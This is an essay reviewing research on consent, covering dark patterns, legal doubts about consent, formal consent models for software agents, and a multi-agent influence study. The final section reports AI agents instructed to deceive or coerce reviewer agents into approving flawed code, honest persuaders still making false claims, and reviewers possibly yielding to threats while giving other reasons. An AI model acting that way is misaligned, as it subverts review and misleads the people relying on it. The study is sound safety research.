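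Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, describe sceptics who think regulation is unnecessary because consumers who care enough will protect themselves. Some surely do, since more than half of the participants turned down even the aggressive offer. But people who never asked for the plan have to make the effort to decline it, and the researchers found less educated participants were more likely to give in. Other studies have found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns, so it isn't clear who is most at risk. A regulator need not settle this before acting. It could ask companies that test their designs for their figures on how many more people agree when refusing is difficult.

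### Relying on consent more and trusting it less

Levinson and Pozen argue that such problems occur throughout American law. Over the past fifty years, lawmakers have relied more and more on markets and private agreements, and so on consent, to justify what happens to people, while people have become more doubtful that consent can do this. Critics have drawn attention to inequalities of wealth, race and sex that make it hard to refuse. Psychologists have documented the mistakes people predictably make. Political polarisation has made it harder for groups to agree, which creates pressure to lower the standard for agreement.

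Online contracts are a clear case of doubtful consent. In one experiment, 98 per cent of the people who signed up to a fake social network failed to notice that its terms required them to hand over their firstborn child. Plea bargaining, in which defendants plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence, is another case. In 1970, the US Chief Justice said that the courts could cope only if at least 90 per cent of defendants pleaded guilty. Courts that need so many guilty pleas have a strong reason not to look closely at how prosecutors get them.

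Levinson and Pozen use "crisis of consent" to mean a loss of faith in consent's value. They don't claim that people today consent less freely than their ancestors did, and they acknowledge that the law once treated wives as having consented to give up their legal identity when they married. They know of no polls that track public confidence in consent, so they infer the loss of faith from what scholars, campaigners and lawmakers say in many fields. This is good evidence that experts are worried, but weaker evidence about everyone else. The survey of deceived agreement showed that many laypeople think a person can consent even when someone has lied to her about a deal-breaker.

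They describe four ways of responding:

- **Lower the standard.** Courts can treat a click as consent even though nobody reads the terms. This keeps business moving, but it gives up much of what made consent worth having.
- **Stop relying on consent.** Lawmakers can ban certain uses of data, or universities can forbid relationships between teachers and students, whether or not anyone agrees.
- **Strengthen the rules that protect consent.** The GDPR does this, as do laws that require doctors to inform their patients.
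- **Change the background conditions.** Governments can break up dominant companies, or support unions so that workers don't have to bargain alone.

Levinson and Pozen consider the last of these the best solution, because stricter rules about individual transactions leave the underlying inequalities in place. But it involves what they call a "consent–consent tradeoff". For example, requiring every worker to pay towards a union lets it bargain on more equal terms and gives workers as a group more power to refuse an employer's offer, but it takes away the choice of those who would rather not pay.

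For cases like Kumar's, their advice about when to give up on consent is more useful. They think relying on consent is hardest to justify where people value it mainly as a means to something else, such as privacy, and it regularly fails to provide that. If a company can get almost anyone to click "accept", a ban on selling medical data will protect people better than another box to tick, though it overrides the wishes of anyone who would gladly sell. Giving up on consent in sexual relations would be monstrous, because consent there isn't a means to some other goal that the law could pursue without it.

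### Agents that consent for people

Giving the weaker party a capable software assistant can make the parties more equal. The assistant could read the terms, compare offers and spare the person the embarrassment of saying no. But an assistant that acts for someone also needs to know when it must ask other people for consent, and what counts as getting it.

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) argues that AI researchers had hardly studied this problem. In his example, an agent that posts photographs for Alice must respect both her wishes and those of the friends who appear in them. Singh proposes nine criteria for consent. The person consenting must communicate it without being coerced, and their relevant beliefs must be true and complete. They must be mentally fit, intend to consent, be paying attention and meet legal requirements such as a minimum age. The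 recipient must not mislead them or hold them in subjection.

The criteria cover most ways consent can fail, but nobody could meet the demand for complete beliefs. The subjection condition comes closest to Kumar's problem, but Singh doesn't explain how much power amounts to subjection or how an agent could detect it. He offered the criteria as a starting point for research and didn't build a system that applies them.

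*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed model. It treats consent as an action and records each instance as a giver, a receiver, the terms they agree on, the receiver's stated goal and the act in question. The main example is a real dispute about Facebook, which allegedly stored biometric data from users' photographs without consent when it suggested whom to tag. In the model, Facebook asks to scan a photograph, and the user allows this to suggest a tag but not to collect biometric data. An agent working for Facebook could then check its permissions before each act, and these would let it scan the photograph but not store the biometric data.

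An instance of consent can be in one of seven states. It starts in negotiation and becomes active if the parties agree, or "deferred" if they don't. Active consent ends when the parties have honoured the terms, when one of them breaks the terms or withdraws, or when the permission expires unused. These states help track what people have agreed to, and would reveal if an agent scanned the photograph but broke its promise to suggest a tag.

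The model does much less to show whether the consent was genuine. Apeiron and colleagues don't specify how the negotiation works, so their procedure records only whether it succeeded. If Facebook's agent knew exactly how to get each user to say yes, the consent would still become active as usual. In one step of the procedure, an agent decides what goal to state, which need not be its real one. They suggest that the model can help identify deception. It can do so if the agent later acts outside the terms, but it can't detect a lie that got the user to accept them. They have not yet tried the model in a working system or with users.

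Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, considers decisions that affect many agents at once. The axiom is that no one should be bound by a commitment they didn't authorise, with each party's standing weighted by its stake. Let *s*ᵢ be the stake of party *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if that party consents and 0 if not. A decision meets the threshold *θ* if

Σ *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ≥ *θ* Σ *s*ᵢ.

Suppose three parties have stakes of 5, 3 and 2, and only the last refuses. The consenting parties hold 8/10 of the total stake, which is enough if the threshold *θ* is 0.75. But the axiom sets *θ* at 1, so anyone with a stake, however small, can block the decision. Farzulla treats lower thresholds as practical compromises that bind some people without their authorisation.

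In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Farzulla reports that his formula for predicting how much trouble agents would have in coordinating, which combined stakes, conflicting goals and missing information, did worse in his own simulations than a model that treated those factors separately. He also warns that smooth cooperation is not evidence of consent, since people may keep quiet because they can't leave or are afraid to object. More importantly for Kumar's problem, he accepts that *c*ᵢ records only an act. It doesn't show that the party was informed, was free from coercion or had acceptable options, and a system could shape the available answers before asking for one.

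Farzulla suggests measuring a party's real influence by how often the outcome would change if its message changed. This would expose a veto that nobody has time to use, but not Tom's influence over Walter. Walter has full influence by this measure because the outcome depends entirely on what he says, even though Tom has arranged what Walter will say. Farzulla also advises examining separately who drew up the options and who chose among them. This is more helpful because Walter's choice between moving and staying doesn't authorise Tom to decide when and how Walter makes that choice.

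### When agents influence each other

A software adviser protects people only if others can't steer it. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with recent language models. In three of their settings, one agent asked a reviewing agent to approve something the reviewer had good reason to reject, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the requesting agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. To make coercion possible, they gave the requesting agent tools that could penalize the reviewer or put a named person at risk.

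The table gives the average rise in the approval rate, in percentage points. One column includes every run, while the other includes only runs in which the requester tried what it was told to try and broke none of its other instructions.

| Instruction to the requester | All runs | Runs that followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 |

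Deception worked best. The reviewers usually recognised threats, and when they rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80 per cent of the time. When they approved such a request, they never gave the threat as their reason. The accompanying arguments alone may have persuaded them, or they may have given in to the threat and used the arguments as a respectable excuse.

The figures don't separate the effects of the three kinds of influence. Agents told to persuade honestly still made false claims in 57 per cent of runs. The requester could also keep arguing after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, so part of each effect may come from the extra chances to get a yes. Smith and colleagues add that they studied only pairs of agents, that a well-designed review process wouldn't give the requester such power over the reviewer, and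 that the models may have behaved differently if they realised it was a test.

Even with these limits, the results suggest that an adviser that resists threats may still be easy to deceive. Such an adviser would probably notice if Tom threatened to stop visiting unless Walter sold the house. It would be less likely to notice that Tom had given it a false estimate of the repair costs. Unless it could get its own estimate, it would pass the false one on to Walter as independent advice.
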